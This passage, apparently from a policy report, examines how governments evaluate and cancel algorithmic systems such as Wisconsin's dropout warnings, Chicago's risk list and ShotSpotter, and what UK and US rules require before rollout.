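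Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped by comparing pupils just above and just below the cutoff. The system added a margin of about 0.03 to each pupil's estimated chance of graduating, and labelled the pupil high-risk if the result was below 0.785. Two pupils with nearly identical results, such as 0.784 and 0.786, could therefore get different labels, the first high-risk and the second moderate.

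Imagine a graph with this adjusted score along the bottom and the graduation rate up the side. The line should slope upwards, since pupils with better scores graduate more often. If high-risk labels bring useful help, pupils just below 0.785 will do better than the slope predicts, and the line will have a jump there. The size of the jump is the effect of the label. Researchers estimate it by fitting a line on each side:

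graduated = α + τH + γd + βdH + error

Here H is 1 for pupils with a high-risk label and 0 for the others, and d is the distance of the score from the cutoff. γ and β let the two lines have different slopes, and τ is the jump at the cutoff. Perdomo and colleagues used only pupils within 0.01 of the cutoff, where the comparison is fairest.

The method assumes that without the labels, graduation rates would have changed smoothly across the cutoff. That assumption would fail if another programme used the same cutoff, or if teachers could nudge a pupil's score below it to get the pupil help. A researcher can check whether unusually many pupils score just to one side of the cutoff, or whether facts fixed before the labelling, such as family income, also jump there. A researcher can also vary how close to the cutoff pupils must be to be included in the comparison. Perdomo and colleagues did this,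 and their conclusion did not change.

| Change of label | Pupils near the cutoff | Effect on graduating on time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | 4.8 points higher | 2.0 lower to 11.6 higher |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | 2.2 points higher | 2.7 lower to 7.1 higher |

So the labels may have helped a great deal or not at all. An increase of nearly 5 points would be large, about the gap between a Wisconsin school with a below-average graduation rate and one with a high rate. But this method uses only 1,888 of the 215,000 pupils, so the true effect would have to be nearly 10 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A 75% confidence interval, the level the Crime Lab seems to have used, runs from 0.8 to 8.7 points, so anyone who accepts the Chicago sensors on that standard should accept Wisconsin's labels too.

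The result also applies only to pupils near the cutoff. It is weak evidence about those with much worse prospects, who may need more help than a school counsellor can offer. It also measures only the effect of the label, not of the whole system. If counsellors used the scores and ignored the labels, the system could have helped many pupils without producing any jump at the cutoff.

The analysis included only the districts that looked at the scores at least once a year, about two-thirds of the total. But Liu and colleagues point out that the state did not prescribe what schools should do for a high-risk pupil or systematically record what they did. If the labels had no effect, it could be because tutoring did not work or because nobody offered any.

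Perdomo and colleagues describe an earlier randomised trial of similar systems, whose results were not much more encouraging. The trial covered 73 schools in three other Midwestern states. After a year, slightly fewer pupils were frequently absent in the schools with a system, but suspensions and low grades did not change.

### Would a simpler list have done as well?

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed to score individual pupils. They trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local incomes. They took the 11% of pupils each model rated most at risk, the same share the state labelled high-risk. About 61% of the pupils in the full model's group graduated on time, compared with 68% in the simpler model's group.

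The full model was better at finding future dropouts. But if help raises any struggling pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, then helping a hundred pupils from either the full model's list or the simpler one produces five more graduates, and the extra accuracy adds none. The simpler list is also cheaper, and it identifies schools that might benefit from smaller classes or better buildings.

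This argument assumes that help is equally effective for both groups, which the study did not test. The estimate of 5 points is uncertain and comes from pupils near the cutoff. The simpler list also leaves out struggling pupils in good schools, although those schools may have more staff to notice them. Still, the argument is a sensible challenge to any vendor selling individual predictions. As with the crime maps in Los Angeles, the buyer should compare the product with a cheap alternative rather than with no information.

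Wisconsin's scores also differed by race among pupils who were equally likely to graduate, which the overall accuracy figure did not show. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, white pupils had scores of around 0.35, while pupils of other races had scores closer to 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have reached white pupils before pupils of other races who needed help just as much.

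### When there is nothing to compare

All of these methods need a comparison group that did not get the system, got it later, or fell just on the other side of a cutoff. Wisconsin made its scores available to schools statewide, so researchers could study the labels but had no similar schools without the system to show whether it raised graduation overall. A company that updates an AI model for every customer on the same day has the same problem. A large, immediate change in outcomes might still be convincing, but a gradual one would be impossible to separate from everything else that was changing.

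Even a staggered rollout provides only a temporary comparison. In Detroit, the neighbourhoods without sensors got them in October 2022, so a study of this kind would miss any effect that takes more than 19 months to appear.

Missing records are just as damaging. Chicago's police told Topper and Ferrazares that they had no detailed records of what officers found when responding to alerts before 2019, so the researchers could not properly compare the value of those trips with that of trips for ordinary emergency calls. When Wisconsin changed its software, it lost its records of which schools had looked at the scores before 2018.

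The problem is worst when the new system also measures the outcome. In Columbia, recorded shootings rose sharply after gunshot sensors were installed, and Boehme and colleagues attribute this to better detection rather than more gunfire. A city that starts counting gunshots on the day its sensors are switched on has no earlier count to compare with. It could get one by running the sensors for several months before sending officers to any alerts.

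## Why are deployed systems switched off, and does evidence decide?

Officials may end a system because an evaluation found that it did not work, or because of its cost, a lawsuit, a scandal or an election promise. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) tried to find out how often such factors contribute. They found 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled, paused or banned.

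### Sixty-one cancelled systems

The researchers asked experts in each country for examples and searched news reports and official documents. They recorded every factor that seemed to influence each decision. Most systems had more than one factor, so the counts add up to 147.

| Factor | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Officials' doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
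| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials' concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Withdrawal by the company selling the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

Doubts about effectiveness were the most common factor, present in 31 cases. This category covers any concern within government that a system was not doing its job, whether from a trial, an audit or a hunch, so the 31 systems did not necessarily fail an impact evaluation. "Legal action" is similarly broad. In nine of the 19 cases, city councils had banned facial recognition or predictive policing, so only about ten involved lawsuits or formal complaints. Of the 61 cases overall, 18 were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, often in places that may never have used the technology.

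The search method probably exaggerates the role of journalists and campaigners, because a department that quietly lets a licence lapse after disappointing results leaves little trace. The study also left out systems that stayed in use. If newspapers criticised just as many of those, the 24 media investigations would be poor evidence that bad press leads to cancellation.

Governments cancelled 31 of the systems only after putting them into use, compared with nine after a pilot. Government reviews or legal challenges, which can take years, ended 18 of those 31. Australia's "robodebt" system wrongly accused thousands of people of being overpaid benefits and left them to prove otherwise. It ran for nearly four years despite critical reviews and press coverage. A Dutch court ruled in 2020 that a system for detecting welfare fraud violated human rights. A system can break the law this way whether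 or not it catches fraudsters, so a lawsuit may end it without anyone measuring its effect.

### Chicago's list of people at risk

In 2012 police in Chicago began scoring people by how likely they were to shoot someone or be shot. For a pilot in 2013, headquarters sent district commanders a list of the 426 people with the highest estimated risk and let the commanders decide what to do about each person.

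Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the pilot for RAND. They compared people on the list with people who were not on it but whose records gave them a similar chance of being chosen (propensity score matching). Those on the list were neither more nor less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers used the list to look for suspects after shootings.

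The finding on victims is weaker than it sounds, because few people are shot in any year, even among those at high risk. In a hypothetical example, if 5% of the people on the list would otherwise have been shot during the study and the programme halved that share, a comparison with 426 similar people would have only about an even chance of detecting the reduction.

According to Upturn (2017), an American group that studies technology and justice, the police contested RAND's conclusion. When the evaluation came out, they announced that they were already using the fifth version of the model. Commanders had no agreed way to keep the people on the list safe, and a newer version would not have given them one, even though it might well have predicted better.

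The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) confirms that neither the police nor RAND evaluated versions two to five. By July 2018 almost 400,000 people had a score, because the model covered everyone arrested in a four-year period. People who had been shot but never arrested had no score. The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. One commander thought that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but police records identified only 16% as gang members.

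The police shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, more than three years after RAND's evaluation and one month after the federal grant ran out, so the end of the grant explains the timing better than the evaluation does. The inspector general's review may have made the programme harder to defend, because the police knew about it while it was under way, although its findings did not come out until the following January. For years the police had used a model built by a local university, but when they announced the shutdown they still had no copy they could run themselves.

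### Los Angeles and Amsterdam

Los Angeles police ran a programme called LASER, which gave people points for things such as violent arrests and gang membership to identify "chronic offenders". They also used PredPol's burglary maps. A review of both, published by the police department's inspector general in March 2019, found that officers chose chronic offenders inconsistently and that nearly half of those chosen had at most one arrest for a violent crime. The records of how long officers spent in the boxes marked on PredPol's maps were too unreliable to show whether the maps had reduced crime.

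The department had already suspended the list of chronic offenders in 2018, after pressure from campaigners, and it ended the rest of LASER a month after the review. It kept using PredPol until April 2020, when the police chief said the department could no longer afford it during the pandemic. A randomised trial in Los Angeles had given little reason to prefer PredPol to an analyst's map, but that was not the explanation he gave. Cost and effectiveness are hard to separate, though, because a chief with good evidence that the software prevented burglaries might have found the money.

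Evaluation was more decisive in Amsterdam, where the city built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported on it in 2025. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share that found real problems, and no bias against particular groups. An early version was biased against people who were not Dutch, so developers adjusted the training data until the bias had largely disappeared in tests. They then tried the model on real applications for three months in 2023. The city dropped it after it flagged more people than caseworkers did, was no better at finding problems, and wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others.

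Amsterdam had decided beforehand what the model needed to achieve, and no department had come to depend on it. Similarly, according to Redden and colleagues, the German state of Baden-Württemberg asked outside researchers to review a crime-forecasting product during its trial and used their findings when deciding not to adopt the product.

### Chicago turns off its gunshot sensors

By early 2024, researchers had studied Chicago's ShotSpotter gunfire sensors unusually closely and had found no clear reduction in shootings and slower responses to other emergencies. But Brandon Johnson had already promised during his mayoral campaign to end the contract. OPB's *Chicago will drop controversial ShotSpotter gunfire detection system Portland considered* (2024) describes the case that had made the system notorious, in which an officer responding to an alert shot and killed 13-year-old Adam Toledo.

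Johnson announced the cancellation in February 2024. Eric Piza, who helped lead the largest study of the sensors in Chicago, wrote in Vital City that he had presented his results to city officials only a couple of weeks earlier. He does not know how much they influenced the decision. Johnson had already made his promise by then, so the results cannot have prompted it, but they may have made it easier to keep.

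Supporters of the system also had figures. WBEZ (2024), a Chicago public radio station, reported police data showing that officers responded over two minutes faster to incidents with only a ShotSpotter alert than to those where someone had also called 911. The incidents may have differed in other ways, and police could have responded faster to gunfire but more slowly to everything else. Still, the figures helped council members who wanted to keep the sensors. South Side Weekly reported that a working group of officials, activists and others, which met to discuss alternatives, also recommended keeping them.

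The city turned the alerts off in September 2024. A few weeks later, Type Investigations (2024) published an analysis, done with South Side Weekly, which found that the sensors had routinely missed shootings in the areas they covered.

### Did emergency responses get faster?

Turning a system off gives researchers a second chance to measure its effect. If sending officers to sensor alerts had slowed responses to other emergencies, those responses should have sped up once the alerts stopped.

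In May 2026 the UChicago Justice Project reported that they had, by an average of 4.2 minutes in police beats that used to have sensors. Its analysis covers the most urgent calls, excluding those about gunfire. A second comparison uses the same months of each year.

| Comparison | Beats that had sensors | Other beats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before and after the shutdown | 4.22 minutes faster | 2.04 minutes faster | 2.18 minutes |
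| January to September, 2024 and 2025 | 2.36 minutes faster | 1.10 minutes faster | 1.26 minutes |

SoundThinking, which sells ShotSpotter, published *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, in which its chief executive, Ralph Clark, attacked the analysis. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) makes several of the same objections. The magazine's publisher, the Manhattan Institute, has been more sympathetic to the technology than most, but does not sell it.

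Both are right that 4.2 minutes is the wrong figure. Responses also became faster where there had never been sensors, so about half of the improvement must have had another cause. The six months before the shutdown were mostly spring and summer, and the six months after it were mostly autumn and winter, when Chicago has fewer emergencies.

The second comparison accounts for the seasons and still leaves a difference of 1.26 minutes. Clark writes that a fair year-on-year comparison would have shown almost no effect, but he gives no figures for one. He also describes the gap between the two groups of beats as a seasonal pattern that recurs every year in Chicago. His monthly figures cover only one year, so they cannot show that the pattern repeats.

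A better objection is that the end of alerts was probably not the only cause of the winter gain. In July and August 2024, just before the shutdown, average response times were almost identical in the beats that would lose their sensors and in the others. In October and November, the beats that had lost their sensors were only 0.5 to 0.7 minutes faster. The gap then jumped to 2.5 minutes in December. If the gain came from officers no longer having to answer alerts, much more of it should have appeared in October.

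Clark also complains that the project left out calls about gunfire. City Journal accepts that studying other emergencies separately is reasonable, as long as readers are clearly told. The omission still limits the conclusion, because gunshot victims may now wait longer while heart attack patients wait less.

Clark also objects that the beats without sensors are too peaceful to be a fair comparison. Different levels of crime would not matter if response times in the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. But violence was falling across the country. If urgent calls fell most in the most violent beats, officers there would have had more time to spare even with the sensors on. The project's figures cannot rule this out.

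City Journal doubts that alerts could have mattered much, since police received 2,000 to 3,000 a month that came without a 911 call, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 of the most urgent 911 calls. This is a less convincing objection, because a little extra work can cause long delays when officers are already busy. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average wait is proportional to

u ÷ (1 − u)

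where u is the share of time that officers are busy. If alerts raise u from 80% to 82%, this rises from 4 to about 4.6, and callers wait 14% longer. Chicago's alerts were also concentrated in the most violent districts, not spread evenly over the city.

The best estimate from the shutdown is therefore that the sensors delayed other responses by 1.26 minutes. This estimate is shaky because the project gives no confidence interval and the city's records of response times are unreliable. But it is similar to the delay of one and a half to two minutes that Topper and Ferrazares found when the sensors were installed. The two comparisons come from different years and have partly different weaknesses, so together they make it fairly likely that the sensors slowed other responses.

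### Did more people die?

Homicides in Chicago fell by about 29% in 2025, the first full year without the sensors, according to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026). They fell by about 32% in the areas that used to have sensors. Johnson cited the project's analysis as proof that his policies were working.

The figures show that turning the sensors off did not cause a wave of killings, but they are much weaker evidence that it did no harm. City Journal points out that murders fell by nearly half over four years both in Chicago and nationally, so the decline could easily hide a small harm. Comparing 32% with 29% does not help much, because most of the city's shootings happen in the areas that had sensors.

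They do provide a rough check on the University of Chicago Crime Lab's estimate of 85 lives saved a year. If the sensors had cut the share of gunshot victims who died from about 17% to 13%, turning them off should have raised deaths by about 30% for the same number of shootings. For homicides to fall by 32% despite this, they would have had to fall by nearly half if the sensors had stayed on:

1 − (0.68 ÷ 1.31) ≈ 0.48

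Such a large fall in one year is possible but unlikely, which is a reason to doubt the full 85, though a smaller benefit would still fit the figures. A better test would repeat the Crime Lab's method in reverse. If the sensors saved lives, the share of victims who die should have risen after September 2024 on the side of each district border that lost the sensors, compared with the other side.

Chicago could have learned more by turning the system off gradually. South Side Weekly reported in 2024 that the city had extended the contract through November to give police time to adjust. During those last two months, officials could have turned off the alerts in a few districts at a time, in random order. Two months would have been too short to measure the effect on deaths, but with tens of thousands of urgent calls a month, it might have been enough for a good estimate of the effect on response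 times. The city could also have left some sensors recording without sending alerts to officers. Clark says that fewer than 20% of gunfire incidents in Chicago lead to a 911 call. If he is right, the city now has no record of most of its gunfire and cannot tell how often people needed help and didn't get it.

### A new pilot, and another deadline

In a letter on 20 October 2026, the city's chief procurement officer, Sharla Roberts, told the council that a pilot of gunshot detection and other technologies would begin in six districts within two weeks. She wrote that it would let officials "independently evaluate vendors' claims" before investing long-term. The aim was sensible, and the other districts that had lost their sensors could have served as a comparison group. But *Facing City Council grilling, Johnson administration suddenly announces gunshot detection 'pilot'* (Hecke, 2026) reports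 that the letter arrived shortly before a hearing about why the city had still not replaced ShotSpotter, and that nobody from the administration attended. One alderman said that the police department had not been consulted.

The plan soon changed, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*. Focal News' *Chicago's Public Safety Tech Pilot May Include AI Gun Detection* (2026) reports that, as of 18 November, the pilot had no start date but might begin early in 2027. One company that hopes to join uses AI to look for visible guns in security camera footage, which is a different task from detecting the sound of shots. Meanwhile, more than 72% of voters had backed the return of gunshot detection in a referendum.

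That same day the council gave Roberts 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). If she awards one by then, the city will have chosen a system before its pilot has produced any results. Johnson, who is running for re-election, also has a political reason to be seen to act. Neither the vote nor the referendum can show which product works, though both are legitimate ways to decide what the public wants.

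### Renewals in Detroit and Phoenix

Detroit's council voted 5–4 in June 2026 to keep ShotSpotter until the end of March 2027. BridgeDetroit puts the cost of the extension at $2 million and of the whole contract at $9 million. The police chief wanted time to consider bids from rival companies, according to *Detroit may replace its controversial ShotSpotter technology* (2026).

SoundThinking credits ShotSpotter with a 26% reduction in fatal shootings, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter* (2026). But council member Mary Waters, who voted against the extension, says in CBS News' *Detroit City Council to weigh in on ShotSpotter renewal* that nothing shows it has been effective. The Detroit study by Davis and colleagues is a better guide than either claim. It found a small fall in violent crime that could have been due to chance.

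Phoenix had even less evidence. On 2 December 2026 its council voted 8–1 to spend up to $6.1 million over five years on a different product, FireFLY. *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that an internal police evaluation found response times in the targeted areas had fallen from 18 minutes to 12. But the police installed most of the sensors when they opened two real-time crime centres, and the centres could also have made responses faster. Crime fell in the same areas, but a police commander acknowledged that too many other things had changed to credit FireFLY.

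A 2021 study from Arizona State University found "preliminary support" for the sensors and called for a more rigorous evaluation. Buchanan asked the police for a more recent evaluation, but five years after the study they had not given him one. Most studies of gunshot detection concern ShotSpotter, so their disappointing results may not apply to FireFLY, which is a reason to test FireFLY itself. The police move 25 of their 291 sensors around the city as needed, and they could have tested the system cheaply by choosing some of those locations by lottery.

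### When does an evaluation decide?

A court order or an expired grant can end a system even if officials want to keep it, whereas an evaluation is only advice. Dane County kept its risk scores after a disappointing trial, and Chicago kept its list for three years after RAND's evaluation. Both evaluations came after staff had got used to the system, and both found no clear benefit rather than obvious harm. Officials could reasonably reply that the study might have missed a benefit, or that the system had since improved.

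Scandals are more likely to force a decision because they involve identifiable victims. People who received false debt notices could go to court or talk to reporters. Nobody can identify the callers who waited an extra minute because officers were checking a ShotSpotter alert, so this harm is visible only in an evaluation. A system that causes many small harms may therefore stay in use longer than one that causes a few shocking ones, even if it does more damage overall.

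The decisions that followed evidence most closely came early. Amsterdam, Baden-Württemberg and the Anchorage police were all still running trials, and the Anchorage police declined to keep Draft One when it did not save the time they had hoped for. In each case, the people who asked for the test were also free to reject the product. These are only three cases, and other governments have no doubt ignored the results of their own pilots. But a system is much easier to reject before anyone has reorganised their work around it or defended it in public.

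Evidence also cannot settle every argument about a system. Two people could agree that ShotSpotter helps police find guns and slows other responses by a minute, yet disagree about whether to keep it. They might differ over how much surveillance is acceptable, or how to weigh the risk of another death like Adam Toledo's. A mayor who cancels a contract on those grounds is not ignoring the evidence, but he should not present a later fall in crime as proof that he was right.

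### What disappears with the system

Cancelling a system can destroy the evidence needed to judge it. Chicago's inspector general told the police to remove the old risk scores from their databases and make sure other agencies could no longer see them. This was good advice, because an outdated score could still lead an officer to treat someone as dangerous. But if the police delete every copy, nobody can later check whether the scores were accurate or how officers used them. A city can avoid this by keeping an archive of the scores with the names removed, along with each version of the model and a record of who saw each score and what they did next.

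Chicago's data became public only because the Chicago Sun-Times fought a legal battle for a version without names, which let Upturn and others examine how the list worked. The UChicago Justice Project, by contrast, published the data behind its ShotSpotter analysis. That allowed SoundThinking to find the monthly figures that are now the best argument against the project's headline finding.

When Chicago turned off its ShotSpotter gunfire sensors, researchers still could not measure how much sooner the alerts reached police than 911 calls did. The city had paid for the sensors for years partly to get that earlier warning. In Kansas City, Piza and his colleagues found that alerts typically came 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same gunfire, but they could not make the same comparison in Chicago because usable data were not available.

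## What should be shown before rollout?

A system is easier to reject before staff depend on it, so it matters what the rules require before rollout. Some rules require documentation, which records what a system is for, what data it uses and who is responsible for it. Others require model testing, which checks whether the system's outputs are correct. Fewer require evidence of effect, meaning evidence that people are better off with the system than without it.

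### Why Britain expects more evaluation of AI projects

HM Treasury wants departments to evaluate every project in proportion to its importance. A low-risk scheme that officials already understand may need only light monitoring. Priority goes to projects that are high-profile, expensive, risky or uncertain, or that could fill an important gap in knowledge. For a pilot, officials should count the cost of the full rollout, so a £200,000 pilot of software that would cost £50 million nationally counts as expensive.

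The UK Government's December 2024 AI annex to this guidance argues that many AI projects meet these criteria even when they are small. Few earlier evaluations exist to learn from, and it is hard to predict how staff and the public will use an AI system. The system's effects may also differ between groups, and the software may change after rollout. An AI project will therefore often need more evaluation than an ordinary project of the same size.

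This argument is good for the first department that tries a tool but weaker by the tenth. The annex still recommends a new evaluation whenever a tool moves to a new setting or changes significantly. That is reasonable, because risk scores seem to have helped social workers in Colorado but not judges in Dane County.

The 2026 revision of the Magenta Book did not add much about what should be shown before rollout. HM Treasury's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026) lists AI as one of six areas with substantive changes, but the new material is about evaluators using AI in their own work. A new annex on "Test and Learn" is more relevant because it describes how teams can try out parts of a project on a small scale and improve them as they go. HM Treasury warns that this does not replace an evaluation of the finished version.

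### A worked case: fraud checks on grants

In one of the AI annex's hypothetical cases, a department gives people grants to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions. Applicants send photographs as evidence. An AI system flags suspicious applications, such as two whose photographs seem to show the same thing, and a grant officer decides whether to reject them. The department randomly chooses which officers get the system, and each group assesses about 20,000 applications. Officers with the system reject 10% of applications, compared with 5% for officers without it.

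The extra 1,000 rejections could be fraud that officers would otherwise have missed, or honest applicants wrongly turned away. The department has no direct record of which, so it looks at appeals. Rejected applicants were equally likely to appeal in both groups, and equally likely to win. The annex concludes that the system did not lead officers to reject more legitimate applications.

That conclusion does not follow, because if twice as many applicants are rejected and the same share of them win an appeal, the number of successful appeals also doubles. The table assumes that 4% of rejected applicants win an appeal, and that only one in five wrongly rejected applicants wins one.

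| | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Rejected | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Rejected, then successful on appeal | 40 | 80 |
| Wrongly rejected in total | 200 | 400 |
| Correctly rejected | 800 | 1,600 |

On these figures, the system stops 800 more ineligible grants but denies money to 200 more eligible people. The department might accept that trade-off, but it should do so knowingly. A better measure, suggested in a footnote to the annex, is to have people outside both groups re-check decisions. If they re-checked a random sample of 400 rejections from each group and found about 20% to be wrong, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points.

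The annex also explains how to run the trial with only 12 officers. Each morning, a lottery assigns the system to six of them. Over 20 working days, this produces 120 officer-days in each group (the annex's figure of 60 seems to be a mistake). Switching back and forth may confuse officers, though, or change how they work on days without the system.

### What American agencies must do

American federal rules are stricter about compliance but require weaker evidence. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21, applies both to new systems and to AI that federal agencies already use. Like the EU's AI Act, it reserves its heaviest duties for particular uses, in this case "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

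Agencies must presume that certain listed uses of AI are high-impact, including crime forecasts, bail risk scores, weapon detection, medical diagnosis and checks for benefit fraud. A system can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. An official may decide that a listed use does not qualify, but must explain why in writing. The memorandum does not apply to city police or to national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from its rules on high-impact AI.

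Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it. If the agency cannot examine the model directly, it may send the system queries and study the answers, or give test data to the vendor and get the results. The second option is weaker because the agency has to trust the vendor to run the test properly.

The agency must also write an "AI impact assessment" covering the system's purpose, data and costs, its risks to privacy and civil rights, its expected benefit compared with existing processes, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. An official must then sign to accept the risk, and can do so despite the reviewer's concerns.

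An agency writes an AI impact assessment before anyone can observe the system's effects, so the assessment is not an impact evaluation, despite its name. It rightly includes a comparison with existing processes, but the agency may support the expected benefit with "qualitative analysis" alone. Wisconsin's dropout warnings ranked pupils well but had no clear effect on graduation, and a system like that could probably meet this requirement.

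An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days, review it annually, and publish a summary with the reasons. An agency without any waivers must say so publicly.

Pilots are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer approves them. People should be able to opt out where possible, and the agency should still follow the rules where practicable. The memorandum sets no maximum size or length for a pilot and does not require a comparison group, so an agency could use the exemption and learn very little about the system's effect.

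Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that their high-impact AI followed the required practices. If a system does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". This rule is unusually strong because it covers systems that staff already rely on and applies without a lawsuit or scandal. But it enforces good practice rather than good results, so an agency would have to stop using a useful system that lacked an impact assessment. Agencies must also have a plan to suspend a system that is "not performing at an appropriate level". Because the memorandum does not define that level, a well-documented system that helps nobody could stay in use.

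### A checklist for police forces

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Findings and Recommendation* (2024) comes closer to requiring evidence that an AI tool works. Its checklist helps police forces test a tool in the field before fully adopting it. The committee's law enforcement group included a senior Miami police officer, a lawyer from the ACLU and executives from technology companies.

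A force starts by describing the tool, the limits on its use, and what officers will do differently with it. It then identifies a baseline, which is how officers work without the tool, and chooses the strongest evaluation method it can manage. The checklist ranks methods much as the Maryland scale does, from matching a case with a similar one up to a randomised trial. It ranks blind trials highest. In a blind trial, officers do not know whether a recommendation came from the AI or from another source, as in the Los Angeles trial of crime maps.

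Finally, the force chooses measures that it must be able to collect both with and without the tool. Some concern individual uses, such as how often a weapon detector raises a false alarm, and others concern the whole force, such as the share of cases it solves or the number of mistaken arrests. The force should also check whether errors are more common for some demographic groups. If it buys a tool to prevent crime, it would also need to count crimes.

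The committee cites a study of Miami's real-time crime centre, which found that the odds of solving a violent crime were 66% higher when the centre helped. If police would have solved 40 in every hundred cases without the centre, that implies about 53 with it, an increase of about a third rather than 66%. The study adjusted for the type of crime and the neighbourhood, but nobody assigned cases to the centre at random, so detectives might have asked for help more often when a case looked solvable.

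The committee wanted the Office of Management and Budget to make federal police agencies run field tests and publish the results, even for tools they decided not to adopt. Under the proposal, an agency could skip the test if another had already tested the tool under very similar conditions. This would save small agencies a lot of work, but they would have to judge correctly which conditions matter. The 2025 memorandum did not adopt the proposal. It requires tests that "reflect expected real-world outcomes", but not a field test with a baseline.

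| Source | Documentation | Model testing | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| HM Treasury and UK Government (guidance) | How the project should work, a baseline, and an evaluation plan with a budget | Separate technical checks, which inform the evaluation | Impact evaluation in proportion to the stakes, with a randomised trial where feasible |
| Office of Management and Budget (binding on agencies) | Impact assessment, internal review and a signature accepting the risk | Required before use, through the vendor if necessary | A forecast of the benefit, which need not rest on measurement |
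| National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (advice) | Limits on use, with a published plan and results | Error rates in the field, overall and by group | Comparison with ordinary policing, by the strongest feasible method |

### Can an impact trial come too early?

An impact trial can take a year, while developers may change an AI product every week. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* (Abrol, Chia and colleagues) therefore advises funders not to demand one too soon. It proposes four levels of evaluation for AI products meant to improve health, education or incomes in poorer countries. The table applies the levels to a helpline for pregnant women.

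| Level | Question | For the helpline |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the AI behave as intended? | Are its answers accurate, and does it pass emergencies to a nurse? |
| Product | Do people use it as intended? | Do women come back when they have another question? |
| User | Does it improve what users think, feel or do? | Do women with warning signs go to a clinic sooner? |
| Impact | Does it improve lives at a reasonable cost? | Do fewer mothers and babies become seriously ill than without it? |

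An AI is unlikely to improve anybody's health if its answers are unreliable or nobody uses it. The early levels are also cheap, because developers can rewrite the model's instructions and test it again the same day. If a funder pays for a trial before this work is done and the trial finds no effect, nobody will know whether the cause was a bad idea or bad instructions.

Even at the model level, an average score can hide a serious problem. In an example from Abrol and colleagues, graders score each reply out of five for relevance, empathy and completeness. One woman reports a headache, vomiting and blurred vision, which can be danger signs in pregnancy. If the AI gave her a relevant and kind reply but did not connect her to a nurse, the reply might score 4, 5 and 1, or 67% overall. A slightly cold reply about a family quarrel also got 67% in their example. Abrol and colleagues recommend tracking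 unsafe answers as well, which would distinguish the two replies.

Their argument is convincing as advice about the order of tests, but success at one level is only weak evidence of success at the next. For example, police officers in Manchester often believed that Draft One saved them time, although the trial found no clear saving. Heavy use can even be a bad sign, because students who rely too much on AI can learn less, as Abrol and colleagues acknowledge.

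Delaying a trial also becomes harder to justify as a product spreads. If the helpline is still at the product level but already has a million users, its developers are in effect experimenting on a million people without a comparison group. Delaying the trial is much easier to justify if the developers also delay the wide rollout. The Brazilian state of Espírito Santo waited to expand Letrus, an AI platform that gives students feedback on their essays, until it had run a pilot with a randomised evaluation. Students with Letrus scored higher on national writing tests, and the state then expanded the platform statewide.

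### Designing a rollout to produce evidence

Organisations can rarely give everyone a new system on the same day, because someone has to install it and train the staff. If an organisation chooses by lottery who waits, those people become a comparison group at little extra cost.

**A pilot with a control group.** Wilder and Zhou distinguish pilots from trials. A pilot shows whether a system is practical and what goes wrong, and its organisers can change the system as they learn. Pilots are usually a poor way to measure effects because they are small and the system can change partway through. A larger pilot with a randomised control group can measure effects better if its organisers keep the system stable and choose the outcomes in advance.

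In another of the AI annex's hypothetical cases, civil servants write briefing notes for ministers. A randomly chosen group gets a language model and takes 3 hours 15 minutes per note, compared with 4 hours 55 minutes in the control group. Experts who do not know who had the model rate both groups' notes about equally. The civil servants record their own time, which is the weak point of the design. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged theirs, so automatic records would be safer.

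**A waiting list.** In a third hypothetical case, 300 medical practices volunteer to pilot an AI system that warns doctors when a patient's lung disease is getting worse. All 300 get it at once, and the rest of England follows a year later. Nobody asks for an evaluation until then, so the evaluators have to find similar patients elsewhere and hope that they have adjusted for everything that made the volunteers different. If a lottery had given 150 of the volunteers the system immediately and the rest a year later, both groups would have been keen practices. Half of the volunteers would have waited a year for something that might have helped their patients, but that delay is easier to defend when nobody yet knows whether the system works, or when there are not enough devices for everyone.

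**A random order of sites.** When every site must get the system within a fixed period, statisticians can run a stepped-wedge trial, in which a lottery decides the order. Suppose 40 hospitals are to get a sepsis alert. The lottery puts them into four groups of ten, and another group starts every three months. The table shows invented figures for deaths per hundred sepsis patients, in a period when care is improving everywhere.

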